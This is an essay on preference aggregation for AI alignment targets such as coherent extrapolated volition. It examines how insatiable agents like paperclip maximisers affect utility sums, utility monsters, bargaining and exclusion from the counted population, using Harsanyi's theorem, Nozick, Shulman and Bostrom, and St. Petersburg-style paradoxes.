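# Insatiable agents in preference aggregation, and whether an alignment target may leave them out

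## Satiable, insatiable and unbounded preferences, and how they are combined

Preference aggregation combines many individuals' preferences into one ranking or choice. Elections do this, as do markets and committees in their own ways. Several proposals about artificial intelligence also use it. Researchers use the term "alignment target" for what a very powerful AI should aim at, assuming someone can set its aim. A common answer is some combination of what a whole population wants.

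Most people are satiable: they would be nearly content with a modest share of a very large stock of resources. A paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an AI that wants only more paperclips, is insatiable because it values the last ton of steel in the galaxy as much as the first. A person who wants as many happy minds as possible to exist is insatiable in the same way. Such agents are a problem for any combination of preferences, since some methods give them nearly everything and others give them very little. Whether an alignment target may leave them out, and how much they should count if it may not, both depend on what it means to want something more than somebody else does, which is hard to define.

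### What a utility function records

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If the numbers record only a ranking, any numbers in the same order will do. To measure how much better one outcome is than another, decision theorists look at choices between gambles.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This person can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two cities, and we adjust the odds until they like both options equally. If that happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. This is also the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability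 (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

Only some sets of preferences allow this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that it works for an agent whose preferences meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences never run in a circle. If it ranks one prospect between a better and a worse one, it values some mixture of the better and the worse exactly as much as the one in between. Finally, if it prefers one gamble to another, it still does when the same third prospect is mixed into both.

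The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we instead put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok moves to 4. The new function is four times the old one plus one, and it describes the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in their zero and in the size of a degree, and neither is the true scale.

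This matters once there are two people. Suppose a second traveller ranks the cities in the same order and is also indifferent at 3/4. The two have identical utility functions, yet one may think Cardiff wonderful while the other finds all three cities dismal and Cardiff the least so. We can't tell the two cases apart from their choices between gambles. To add their utilities, we need a further assumption about how one person's unit compares with the other's.

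Philosophers disagree about whether that assumption can be true or false. Some hold that utility corresponds to something real in the agent, such as strength of desire. The claim that a maximiser wants its thousandth unit more than a hungry person wants a first meal might then be true or false, but somebody would still have to find a way to measure desire across very different minds. Others treat utility as only a convenient way of writing down preferences. On this view, the claim has no content until someone picks a scale.

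### Four properties that people run together

"Insatiable" can mean at least four things: always wanting more, valuing every unit equally, having no upper limit, and refusing anything short of everything. These properties don't always occur together, and three simple functions show most of the differences. Here x is the amount of resources an agent holds, log is the natural logarithm, and e is approximately 2.718. The last column adds an agent that gets full value from holding all of a stock of 100 units and no value from holding less.

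| Units held | x | log(1+x) | 1−e^(−x) | All 100 or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.632 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.79 | 0.993 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.40 | 0.99995 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.93 | just under 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.62 | just under 1 | 1 |

Always wanting more is the weakest of the four. All three functions have it, including 1−e^(−x), which keeps rising without ever reaching 1. An agent with that function would rather have eleven units than ten, but it would give up very little for the eleventh, since ten units already provide 99.995% of the value it could ever get. So an agent can always want more and still be highly satiable.

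Linear utility makes an agent a maximiser. When utility is x, the amount of a resource the agent has, the hundredth unit adds as much as the first, and giving up half the stock means giving up half of everything the agent cares about. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, estimates that civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies. On a moral view that is linear in resources, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way, while the other galaxies were put to no very good use, would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future.

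An agent whose utility function has no upper bound may still get most of the available value from a small share of the resources. Logarithmic utility is an example, because it grows without limit but ever more slowly. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, estimate that between 10^18 and 10^20 stars lie within reach of a technologically mature civilisation. An agent with logarithmic utility in stars would get nine tenths of the value of 10^20 stars from the first 10^18, which is one per cent of the total.

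An agent with a bounded function can also behave like a maximiser. The function 1−e^(−x/10,000) has a ceiling of 1, but with only 100 units available, the agent stays far below it. Half the stock gives the agent 50.1% of the value of the whole stock, so in practice it is a maximiser. Forethought applies the same reasoning to ethics. A view that caps the value of the universe as a whole will behave almost linearly in practice, because the universe is vast, humanity can change its total value only slightly, and a short enough stretch of any smooth curve is close to a straight line. In both cases, behaviour depends on the shape of the function over the resources actually available.

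Unbounded utility has its own problem, the St. Petersburg paradox. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays 2^n dollars if that happens on toss n. The expected payment is 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite. Diminishing returns to money resolve this version, but if the prizes are in units of utility, the expected utility is infinite again. Vann McGee, among others, has argued on such grounds that a rational agent's utility should be bounded. That may be right, but it does little to restrain maximisers, since an agent whose utility has a very distant bound already meets McGee's condition.

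The agent in the last column has an all-or-nothing preference. Its utility function is bounded and it doesn't always want more, but no compromise can satisfy it, because 99 of the 100 units are worth no more to it than none. Some moral views are similar. Forethought describes bounded views on which the future loses at least half its potential value if as little as one resource in 10^22 goes towards bad things. An agent with such a view would demand nearly the whole future, but not because it wants ever more resources.

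### Double or nothing

These differences are clearer in gambles than in the curves. In one example, each agent has ten units and is offered a coin toss that doubles them on heads and takes them all away on tails.

The linear agent is indifferent, since half of 20 is 10, and any improvement in the odds or the prize would make it accept. The logarithmic agent refuses unless the chance of doubling is above about 79%. The agent with utility 1−e^(−x) already has almost everything it wants, so it would accept only if the risk of losing were below about one in 22,000. The all-or-nothing agent is also indifferent, because ten units and twenty are equally useless to it. With fifty units, however, it would take the bet at any odds, even one chance in a million, because doubling is its only way to get the whole stock.

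People seem to resemble the cautious agents, at least where their own lives are concerned. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would much rather have certain power over their own life than a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of no power at all, though the expected number of lives is the same. Forethought describes a choice between a guaranteed good future confined to the solar system and a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. Someone whose view is linear in resources would instead take the gamble. Many people find that fanatical, which is one motive for thinking that value has a ceiling.

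Answers to small gambles reveal much less. An agent with utility 1−e^(−x) and only 0.01 units would accept double-or-nothing at a 50.25% chance of winning, which is almost exactly how the maximiser behaves. Their choices differ noticeably only when the stakes are large enough for the satiable agent to start approaching satiation.

### Extrapolated volition

People's present wishes are a poor guide for a powerful AI because they rest on mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. That choice is a simple case of his extrapolated volition, which is what a person would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves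 better.

Extrapolation applies to more than facts about boxes. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He gives a public-spirited reason, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If Fred had become the person he wishes to be, he would be horrified at the plan, so extrapolation leaves the murder out.

Extrapolation would also have to correct preferences that no utility function fits. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, gives the example of a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One suggested remedy is to work out what the diner would ask for after learning that these preferences are circular. Once preferences have been extrapolated this far, treating each person as having a utility function is less far-fetched, though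 still an idealisation.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the idea to everyone at once. The AI would do what existing humans' extrapolated volitions largely agree on, such as stopping anyone from turning the human race into paperclips, and would leave people alone where they disagree, as with pizza toppings. Yudkowsky also wanted the process to lean towards caution, requiring less agreement to stop something than to bring something specific about.

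Agreement in this sense depends on how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Arbital illustrates the appeal of this with the case of animals. Most people would gain little from hurting them after the arrival of superintelligence, so a small minority that objects strongly should be able to prevent it. But a procedure that gives more weight to stronger preferences has to compare their strength between agents, and choices between gambles cannot provide that comparison. Yudkowsky mentioned stronger emotions and more settled philosophy as signs of strength. It is not obvious how to apply either to a paperclip maximiser, which may have no emotions and whose philosophy is about as settled as possible.

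### Who counts, on what scale, by what rule

Social choice theory studies how individual inputs such as votes, preferences or welfare become collective decisions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that CEV has this structure and that any scheme with this structure requires three choices.

Standing is the question of who counts. For CEV, this is the extrapolated population, the set of individuals whose extrapolated volitions go into the result. Measurement is how to obtain each member's values, including, for utilities, what scale to use. Aggregation is the rule that combines the members' values into a single set. Baum objects that writers on AI ethics have concentrated on measurement and social choice theorists on aggregation, when all three can change the outcome drastically.

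Seth Baum argues that the designers cannot leave these choices to the AI or to the population itself. A collective process can debate who should belong to it, but how it debates depends on how somebody first set it up. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Baum's point seems right, and it applies beyond explicit voting schemes. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe that work on aligning AI with human values tends to rely on social aggregation, often implicitly. So even designers who never think about maximisers are deciding how to treat them.

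### Why great power changes the question

Ordinary elections work without these distinctions. A ballot doesn't record how strongly a voter feels, so a voter who wants vast resources has one vote, the same as a voter who wants a new bus shelter. The winner also controls a limited budget for a limited term, and then there is another election.

People also have less to disagree about when resources are scarce. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes how moral views that recommend the same things today, such as curing disease and ending extreme poverty, diverge as people gain more power to pursue them. The preferences of satiable and insatiable people are similarly close now, since nearly everybody has uses for more resources.

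A superintelligent AI could change both conditions. Bostrom and colleagues consider scenarios in which the first such system, or whoever controls it, gains a large enough advantage to determine the whole future, though they don't claim this is likely. If it did happen, one choice of target would cover everything, and no later election could correct it. The stock would also be enormous. They calculate that the reachable stars could support something like 10^35 human lives, or 10^58 or more digital minds. For somebody who wants as many happy minds as possible, getting one per cent of that instead of all of it would mean losing nearly all the possible value.

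Abundance greatly helps people whose preferences are satiable. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, about six doublings, 5% of output would give every human an income of $40,000 a year. They call values that can be satisfied this way "resource-satiable" and recommend that these get at least the small fraction of resources they need. A reader commenting on the Arbital article points out that growth would not end the conflict between people's preferences. It would be enough for people who only want happy, normal lives, but many people also have preferences about the world at large, and satisfying any of those uses up resources that someone else's would need.

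### Ten agents and 100 units

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose ten agents must divide 100 units of resources. Nine are satiable, each with utility 1−e^(−x) in its own share x. The tenth is a maximiser with utility x. The example assumes that no agent cares what the others hold or do with their shares, though in reality people may well mind what a maximiser does with its resources.

If the maximiser gets everything, its utility is 100 and the other nine have 0 each. If it gets nothing, each of the nine has about 11.1 units and a utility of 0.999985. Giving the nine five units each would bring each one's utility to 0.993 and leave 55 units for the maximiser. The agents' interests still conflict, but the nine can give up a large share of their resources while losing almost no utility, whereas the maximiser loses the same amount of utility with every unit it gives up.

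Comparisons between the agents' utilities depend on the scale chosen for each function. As the functions are written, the first hundredth of a unit of resources adds about 0.01 to the utility of each of the ten agents. But the maximiser's function could equally be written as x/100, which represents the same preferences and runs from 0 to 1 like the others. The same hundredth of a unit would then add only 0.0001 to the maximiser's utility. No choice between gambles by any of the ten would favour one scale over the other.

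There are five main ways to treat the tenth agent. The first is to add its utility to the others' unchanged and accept whatever division gives the highest total, even if that favours what Robert Nozick called a utility monster. The second is to leave it out of the extrapolated population, so that the target reflects only the satiable nine. The third is to keep all ten and rescale their utility functions to a common standard before adding them, which is called normalisation. The fourth is to bargain instead of adding utilities, seeking a division that all ten could accept in preference to a disagreement point, the outcome if talks failed. The fifth is to give every agent a separate share to use as it likes and a say over whatever else concerns it, so that most of what they want never has to go into a single ranking.

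## Counting every preference at full strength

The simplest approach is to treat the maximiser like everybody else. On this view, a strong preference outweighs a weak one by the same margin whoever holds it, and a preference doesn't lose weight because others find it greedy or pointless. The designers would add up the ten agents' utilities and aim for the division with the highest total.

The idea comes from utilitarianism. Jeremy Bentham told readers to sum an act's good and bad effects on each person and judge the act by the balance. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, observes that Bentham gave no reason for adding the effects instead of combining them in some other way, and that John Stuart Mill added little. The economist John Harsanyi gave a reason in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*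 (1955), where he proved that anyone who accepts three fairly modest premises must rank prospects by a sum of individual utilities.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The first premise is that each individual's ranking of gambles meets the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The second is that the overall ranking, of what is better for the group as a whole, meets them too. The third, ex ante Pareto, connects the individual rankings to the overall one. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. "Ex ante" means we compare the gambles before anyone knows how they turn out.

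Given these premises, overall value equals w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + ... + wₙuₙ, where each u is one individual's utility and each w is a positive weight. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves this for two people with very little mathematics.

Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. Suppose an apple has utility 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry has utility 0.8 for Bob. On the overall scale, the outcome where both get bananas has value 1, and the outcome where both get coconuts has value 0. Let w be the overall value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and let v be the overall value of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob.

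Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut either way, nobody minds which Ann gets, so by the Pareto premise the two options are equally good overall. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is therefore worth 0.6w. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob is worth 0.8v.

One coin toss gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry on heads, and a coconut each on tails. Another gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. In both tosses, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. Neither has a reason to prefer one toss, so the two are equally good overall. Half the value of apple-and-strawberry therefore equals half of 0.6w plus half of 0.8v, so apple-and-strawberry is worth 0.6w + 0.8v, a weighted sum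 of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

The premises barely constrain the weights. Replacing the apple and the strawberry with bananas shows only that w and v add up to 1. With equal weights, apple-and-strawberry is worth 0.7. If Ann's weight is 0.99, it is worth 0.602, and the society still satisfies every premise even though it counts Ann 99 times as heavily as Bob.

The weights are also easy to hide. Since the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, we can multiply Ann's utilities by Ann's weight and Bob's by Bob's, then call the total an unweighted sum. Greaves concludes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), who defend a utilitarian reading of the theorem, also admit that they do not derive equal weights.

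Equal treatment needs a further premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use impartiality, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. To apply it to the ten agents, we would have to know how many units make a paperclip maximiser as well off as a person with five. Harsanyi also suggested imagining a rational and sympathetic observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in the group, with that individual's tastes as well as their circumstances. This is a reasonable way to compare Ann with Bob, but it is less clear what the observer should expect from becoming a machine that may have no experiences.

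Harsanyi thought that a rational person must act as if they could make these comparisons, even without the facts to support them. This seems true of the designers of an alignment target, because if they accept the three premises, their target contains an exchange rate between the maximiser's paperclips and other people's dinners, whether or not anyone chose it.

A separate dispute concerns the shape of the utility curves. The economist Amartya Sen objected that utilities inferred from gambles need not measure well-being. In the ten-agent example, the function 1−e^(−x) could describe people who soon have enough, or people who keep benefiting from more but dislike risk. Adding utilities would penalise the second group for their caution. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory, so there was no independent measure for Harsanyi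 to get wrong. But Greaves accepts the criticism about weights, which matter most for the maximiser.

### The plain sum applied to ten agents

With the utility functions as first written, the plain sum is highest when the maximiser gets all 100 units. The maximiser gains 1 utility per unit, however much it has. A satiable person who already has x units gains utility at a rate of e^(−x), which is 1 when they have nothing and falls as they get more. No unit would add more to the total if it went to a satiable person instead, so the highest possible total is 100. Giving the nine people five units each and the maximiser the other 55 would produce a total of only about 64.

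Now suppose we measure the maximiser's utility in units a thousand times larger, so that its function is x/1000. It then gains 0.001 per unit of resources, so maximising the sum means giving resources to each of the nine people until their own gain per unit falls to 0.001. That happens when e^(−x) = 0.001, or x = ln 1000 (about 6.9). The nine people together receive 62 units, which gives each of them 99.9% of the utility they could ever have, and the maximiser gets the other 38.

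The maximiser's preferences are the same as before. Each further tenfold increase in the unit moves about 21 more units of resources to the other nine, and once the unit is about 67,000 times the original, the maximiser gets nothing. Harsanyi's premises rule out a weight of zero but allow any positive weight, so they are compatible with giving the maximiser everything and with giving it nothing.

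A utility monster therefore exists only relative to a choice of scale. However, rescaling cannot turn every agent into one. If we multiply one satiable person's utility by a million and leave the maximiser's at x, that person takes about 13.8 units, after which each further unit adds more to the total if it goes to the maximiser. To take all 100 units, the person would need a multiplier of more than 10^43. An ordinary-looking scale is enough for the maximiser because its utility curve never flattens.

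### Nozick's utility monster

Robert Nozick introduced the utility monster in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains "enormously greater sums of utility" from any sacrifice than the people making it lose. A theory that maximises total utility would then require sacrificing all of us to the monster. Nozick found this unacceptable and so rejected the theory. His argument doesn't depend on such a monster existing, since a moral theory can be wrong about merely possible cases. He preferred "side constraints", which limit how we may treat a person regardless of the total utility.

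Nozick assumed that the monster's gains and other people's losses can be compared in size. Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, makes the same assumption and sorts monsters into kinds. One kind has high, constant marginal utility and takes everything from the start. Another has low, constant marginal utility, so it takes what is left after other people have received something. In the ten-agent example, the same maximiser is the first kind if its utility function is written as x and the second if it is written as x/1000. These two kinds differ only if there is a fact about which scale is correct.

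In a passage that Barta quotes, Daniel Hausman argued that the sizes of utility differences are arbitrary, and that Nozick's monster is therefore impossible. Barta replies that we may one day build agents whose minds we can inspect, and that in practice we have to act as if people's utilities were comparable. Anybody who has to divide resources will find the second reply hard to avoid. But it means only that we must choose some scale, and gives no reason to choose one on which the maximiser wins.

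Derek Parfit replied that we cannot imagine Nozick's monster. Its life would have to be millions of times as worth living as the best human life, a gap Parfit compared to the one between us and a barely conscious oyster. If we can't imagine such a life even dimly, our sense that feeding the monster would be wrong may not be reliable. This seems a fair criticism of Nozick's appeal to intuition, but it applies only to a monster with an extraordinarily good life. A paperclip maximiser is easy to imagine, because it only has to want each new paperclip as much as the last.

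Another reply is that humans are already utility monsters, and we approve of it. *Humans are utility monsters*, an essay on an internet forum, scales up a case of one monster and a million lesser creatures to nine billion monsters and 9 × 10^15 others. For comparison, it estimates that there are about 10^15 ants alone. Yet nobody planning a hydroelectric dam adds up the losses to the squirrels in the valley. Most people would also find it abhorrent to kill all humans to save any number of nematodes, and they cite humans' greater intelligence and emotional complexity as the reason.

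The comparison shows that people aren't consistently shocked by utility monsters, but it is weaker as a defence of them. People may favour humans out of loyalty to their own species rather than because they have compared totals, and someone who takes the essay seriously could just as well conclude that we treat animals badly. The example would also put humans in an uncomfortable position if a machine ever made the same argument about us.

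### Super-beneficiaries

Parfit did allow that enormous totals could come from the number of lives instead of their quality. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could reach such totals in this way and several others. They consider "utility monster" pejorative and use "super-beneficiaries" for beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

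A digital mind could become a super-beneficiary by running thousands of times faster than a brain, which would fit thousands of years of experience into a calendar year. Its designers could also remove the boredom and tolerance that wear down human pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so each month of human life would use enough energy for 120 months of digital life.

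Digital minds can also multiply, since software is easy to copy. Their population could grow until it ran out of resources, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that its claims to support would then be practically insatiable. This could happen even if every mind were easy to satisfy. Suppose each digital mind has the same function as the nine people, 1−e^(−x), and each new unit of resources supports one new mind. Every unit then adds 0.63 to the total, the hundredth as much as the first, so together these satiable minds use resources just as a maximiser would.

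Simple utilitarianism implies that if such minds already existed, humans ought to give them everything and die out, unless humans were still useful. Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise instead, but they argue that rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem. For example, a basic income might go to everyone, including digital minds with at least as strong a claim to it as humans. Equal payments to a fast-growing population would fall below what a human needs to survive. If payments instead went to whoever benefited most, the digital minds would receive them, since the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year. The alternatives are to favour humans over minds with equal moral status and greater needs, or to restrict how digital minds reproduce.

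Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. They accept that we may owe different things to very different kinds of mind, but not that this difference would justify ignoring a stronger need. Nozick treated the monster's demands as a reason to reject the theory that supported them, while Shulman and Bostrom take seriously the possibility that the demands are justified. If they are, leaving these beings out just because they would receive so much would be a serious wrong.

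### Whether a maximiser that feels nothing has a claim

The claims of super-beneficiaries depend on their well-being, and it isn't obvious that a paperclip maximiser has any. If well-being consists of pleasant experience, a machine that feels nothing doesn't benefit from making paperclips. Its utility function would still rise by one with each paperclip, but the function would only describe the machine's choices.

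If well-being consists of getting what one wants, the maximiser has a better case for being counted. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind can have preferences without being conscious if a preference is just part of a good explanation of goal-directed behaviour. Without further conditions, though, a machine could have an excellent life because somebody once pressed a red button that it wanted pressed.

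Philosophers have suggested several such conditions. Some exclude unreasonable preferences, such as those of a person obsessed with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Wanting to fill galaxies with paperclips looks at least as unreasonable. Other conditions require that the agent endorse its preference, or that the preference come with dispositions such as stress or joy. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably meet those requirements. On some theories, achievement is good in itself, whether or not anyone enjoys it. A machine that carried out an immensely complicated plan to convert a galaxy into paperclips might do well by that standard.

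The person who wants as many happy minds as possible has feelings, but most of what they want lies outside their own life, and a second galaxy of happy minds would hardly make that life twice as good. The minds themselves would benefit, whereas a paperclip maximiser with the same galaxy might produce no well-being at all. Yet both agents can have the utility function x, and a sum of preferences would treat them identically.

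This seems to me a serious problem for counting every preference at full strength, at least if we count preferences because satisfying them benefits someone. That reason may support the person who wants happy minds, because those minds would benefit, but it gives little support to the preference for paperclips. One reader of *Humans are utility monsters* asks why anyone else should care how much utility the monster gets. Most people can see why they should care if the monster is happy or suffering. If nobody feels the preference, the reason to care would have to be something like respect for agents as such, and it is not obvious that this respect should grow in proportion to how much an agent wants.

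### When utility has no ceiling

So far the stock has been fixed at 100 units. In practice, a powerful AI would be uncertain how much it could obtain, and adding expected utilities would make it take extreme risks for the maximiser's sake. Suppose it can either divide the 100 units or attempt a project that has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a trillion units and otherwise leaves nothing for anyone. Dividing the units gives a total utility of 100. The project gives the maximiser an expected utility of 1,000, so an AI that maximises the plain sum would choose the project.

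Giving the maximiser less weight only means that a larger prize is needed. If its function is x/1000, the safe division has a total of about 9.03 and the project is worth only 1. But if the prize is ten trillion units, the project is worth 10 and again has the higher total. However small the weight and however small the chance, a large enough prize outweighs everything the nine people could have had. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call this kind of attitude reckless. They note that the best-supported versions of utilitarianism, which rely on expected value, are reckless about creating good lives.

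Sometimes there is no usable expected value. Norton's *Paradoxes For Probability* distinguishes infinite expectations from ill-defined ones. The St. Petersburg game has an infinite expectation, but adding agents' utilities together can easily produce an undefined one. If one agent with linear utility plays the game and another has to pay out prizes determined by separate coin tosses, the sum of their expected utilities is infinity minus infinity.

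Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, use the game to show how a single agent's choices go wrong. Lin values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for the game. A shortened version that pays nothing after n tosses is worth n dollars to Lin, and the full game is better than every shortened version, so the ticket is worth more than any finite sum. But the prize is always finite, so anything worth more than every finite sum would be better than the ticket. Therefore, no possible payment is exactly fair.

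A stranger then offers to swap Lin's ticket for another, played with a different coin, and to add $100. The journey to make the swap costs $50, less than the $100 on offer, so Lin goes. On arrival, Lin learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Lin's own ticket hasn't been played yet and is still worth more to Lin than $116, so Lin goes home without trading. Lin would have done the same after any other result, because every possible prize is finite. Lin could therefore have seen from the start that the trip would end with the same ticket and $50 less. In a variant, someone like Lin who plans ahead pays $50 to avoid free information.

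Lin has violated what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if one option would be at least as good as another after we learned the answer to a question, whatever that answer was, then it is at least as good before we learn it. Standard decision theory includes this principle for questions with finitely many possible answers, and Russell and Isaacs argue that the same reasons support it when there are infinitely many.

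They prove that, given the ordinary conditions on preferences, the infinite version holds exactly when there is no infinite sequence of prospects whose value, measured from a fixed baseline, at least doubles at each step. A maximiser that could have any amount of resources fails this test, because the amounts 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on double in value for it at each step. A maximiser limited to a fixed stock passes, however much it wants the last unit.

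Russell and Isaacs are unsure whether to accept their own conclusion. They cite Vann McGee's objection that if utility has a ceiling, there must be some date so distant that a thousand years of happiness starting then would be worth less to us than a Snickers bar today. That is a strange requirement of rationality. But the alternative is to behave like Lin, and the arguments against Lin closely resemble the arguments for expected utility theory.

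*A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (Goodsell 2020) shows that the problem extends to adding up different people's welfare. In one example, Ann and Bob face two gambles. The first always gives them equal welfare, while in the second a fair coin decides which of them gets more.

| Chance | First gamble, each gets | Total | Second gamble, one gets and the other gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
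| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 4 and 2 | 6 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 8 | 8 and 2 | 10 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 16 | 16 and 2 | 18 |
| and so on | | | | |

In both gambles, Ann and Bob each have a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. If only their individual prospects matter, the gambles are equally good. But the second total is higher by two in every row, so anybody who adds up welfare must think the second gamble is better. Harsanyi derived the sum from a principle of this individual-by-individual kind, but the principle and the sum contradict each other once welfare has no upper limit and gambles can have infinitely many outcomes.

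Goodsell's main proof uses gambles over how many people will exist, all at the same level of welfare, so it doesn't require anyone to have unlimited welfare. Given a few modest assumptions, it shows that two principles contradict each other. The first is that two prospects are equally good if they offer every possible person the same chances of existing and of living well. The second is that a prospect is better if it is more likely to produce good outcomes. Goodsell gives up the first. A potentially unlimited number of ordinary happy lives is enough to produce the contradiction, so the result matters for anyone who wants as many happy minds as possible.

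Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, prove a related conflict for infinite populations without assuming that everyone's welfare fits on one numerical scale. They call all the consistent ways to resolve it "quite radical".

A high ceiling on the maximiser's utility would remove the infinite expectations but do little for the other nine agents. If its utility were 1,000,000 × (1−e^(−x/1,000,000)), the AI would refuse the one-in-a-billion project however large the prize, but it would still give the maximiser all of the 100 units except about a thousandth of a unit.

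## Leaving insatiable maximisers out of the population

The designers could avoid these results by leaving the maximiser out of the extrapolated population. They would still look for the division with the highest total utility, but the total would include only the utility of the nine satiable people. The maximiser's wishes would then matter only if one of them cared about those wishes.

### The ten agents with only nine counted

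The total is now highest when the nine have equal shares. Each of them gets about 11.1 units and a utility of 0.99998, and the maximiser gets nothing.

The choice of scale also matters much less once the maximiser is left out. With the maximiser in the sum, rescaling its utility could change its share from 100 units to none. Without it, multiplying one person's utility by a million gives that person 23.4 units and the other eight 9.6 each, which is still enough for 99.99% of the utility they could ever have. Designers who can't compare the strength of different people's desires could therefore get the comparison badly wrong and do almost no harm. This may be the best practical reason for leaving maximisers out, and it doesn't depend on any claim about what they deserve.

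How much the nine gain from excluding the maximiser depends on what exclusion is compared with. They had nothing under the plain sum. But compared with a division that gives them five units each, exclusion adds less than 0.01 to each person's utility and takes 55 units from the maximiser.

An agent outside the population may still receive something. If one of the nine feels slight sympathy and gains 0.0001 utility for every unit the maximiser has, the allocation with the highest total utility gives the maximiser about 17 units, because the nine value their own last units so little. If all nine feel the same way, it gets about 37. If there is only one sympathiser, a second person who dislikes the paperclips equally would bring the maximiser's share back to zero.

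Nobody seems to have published a full argument for leaving agents out because they are insatiable. We have to reconstruct one, partly from remarks that writers on CEV make about animals, aliens and selfish humans. There are at least five ways to do this.

### Why CEV counts only living humans

CEV counts all existing humans and nobody else. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to start from humanity as it is today and let CEV's result determine whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He thought the starting point should avoid irreversible steps and that the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else.

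Yudkowsky also considered an objector called Dennis, who thinks it fair that Dennis should own the world. He replied that nobody else would advise the programmers to listen to Dennis. Other people might like to own the world themselves, but they have no reason to recommend a rule that gives one person everything if they can't name themselves as that person.

Arbital gives three replies to people who would include all mammals. First, we might be wrong about mammals. If they ought to have a say, our extrapolated volitions will give them one, whereas building their votes in from the start could make a mistake permanent. Second, extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as to rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals. Third, people who want to protect animals can use their own share of influence to do so, but other people may reasonably object that it is unfair for the programmers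 to build in extra votes for that side.

Arbital admits that the worries about mistakes and terrible wishes would equally justify a project team counting only its own members. The team could be wrong to include the rest of humanity, who might want something horrible. So the case for counting all living humans but not other mammals has to rest mostly on fairness. Humans sponsor the project, allow it or might get angry about it, while other mammals do none of these things. On this view, "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option that people can agree on because it stands out.

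Arbital treats other candidates similarly. Intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe might have volitions as alien as a parasitic wasp's, and they aren't here to object. Dead humans probably have more familiar wishes, and some of them, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, contributed to the work, but they can't object either. If the living think it right to include Szilard, their extrapolated volitions can do so.

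Arbital includes young children and uncontacted tribes, even though they can't protest either. Ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead. These people will live in the future that the AI shapes, and their relatives might take offence. Including them also keeps the boundary of the population simple.

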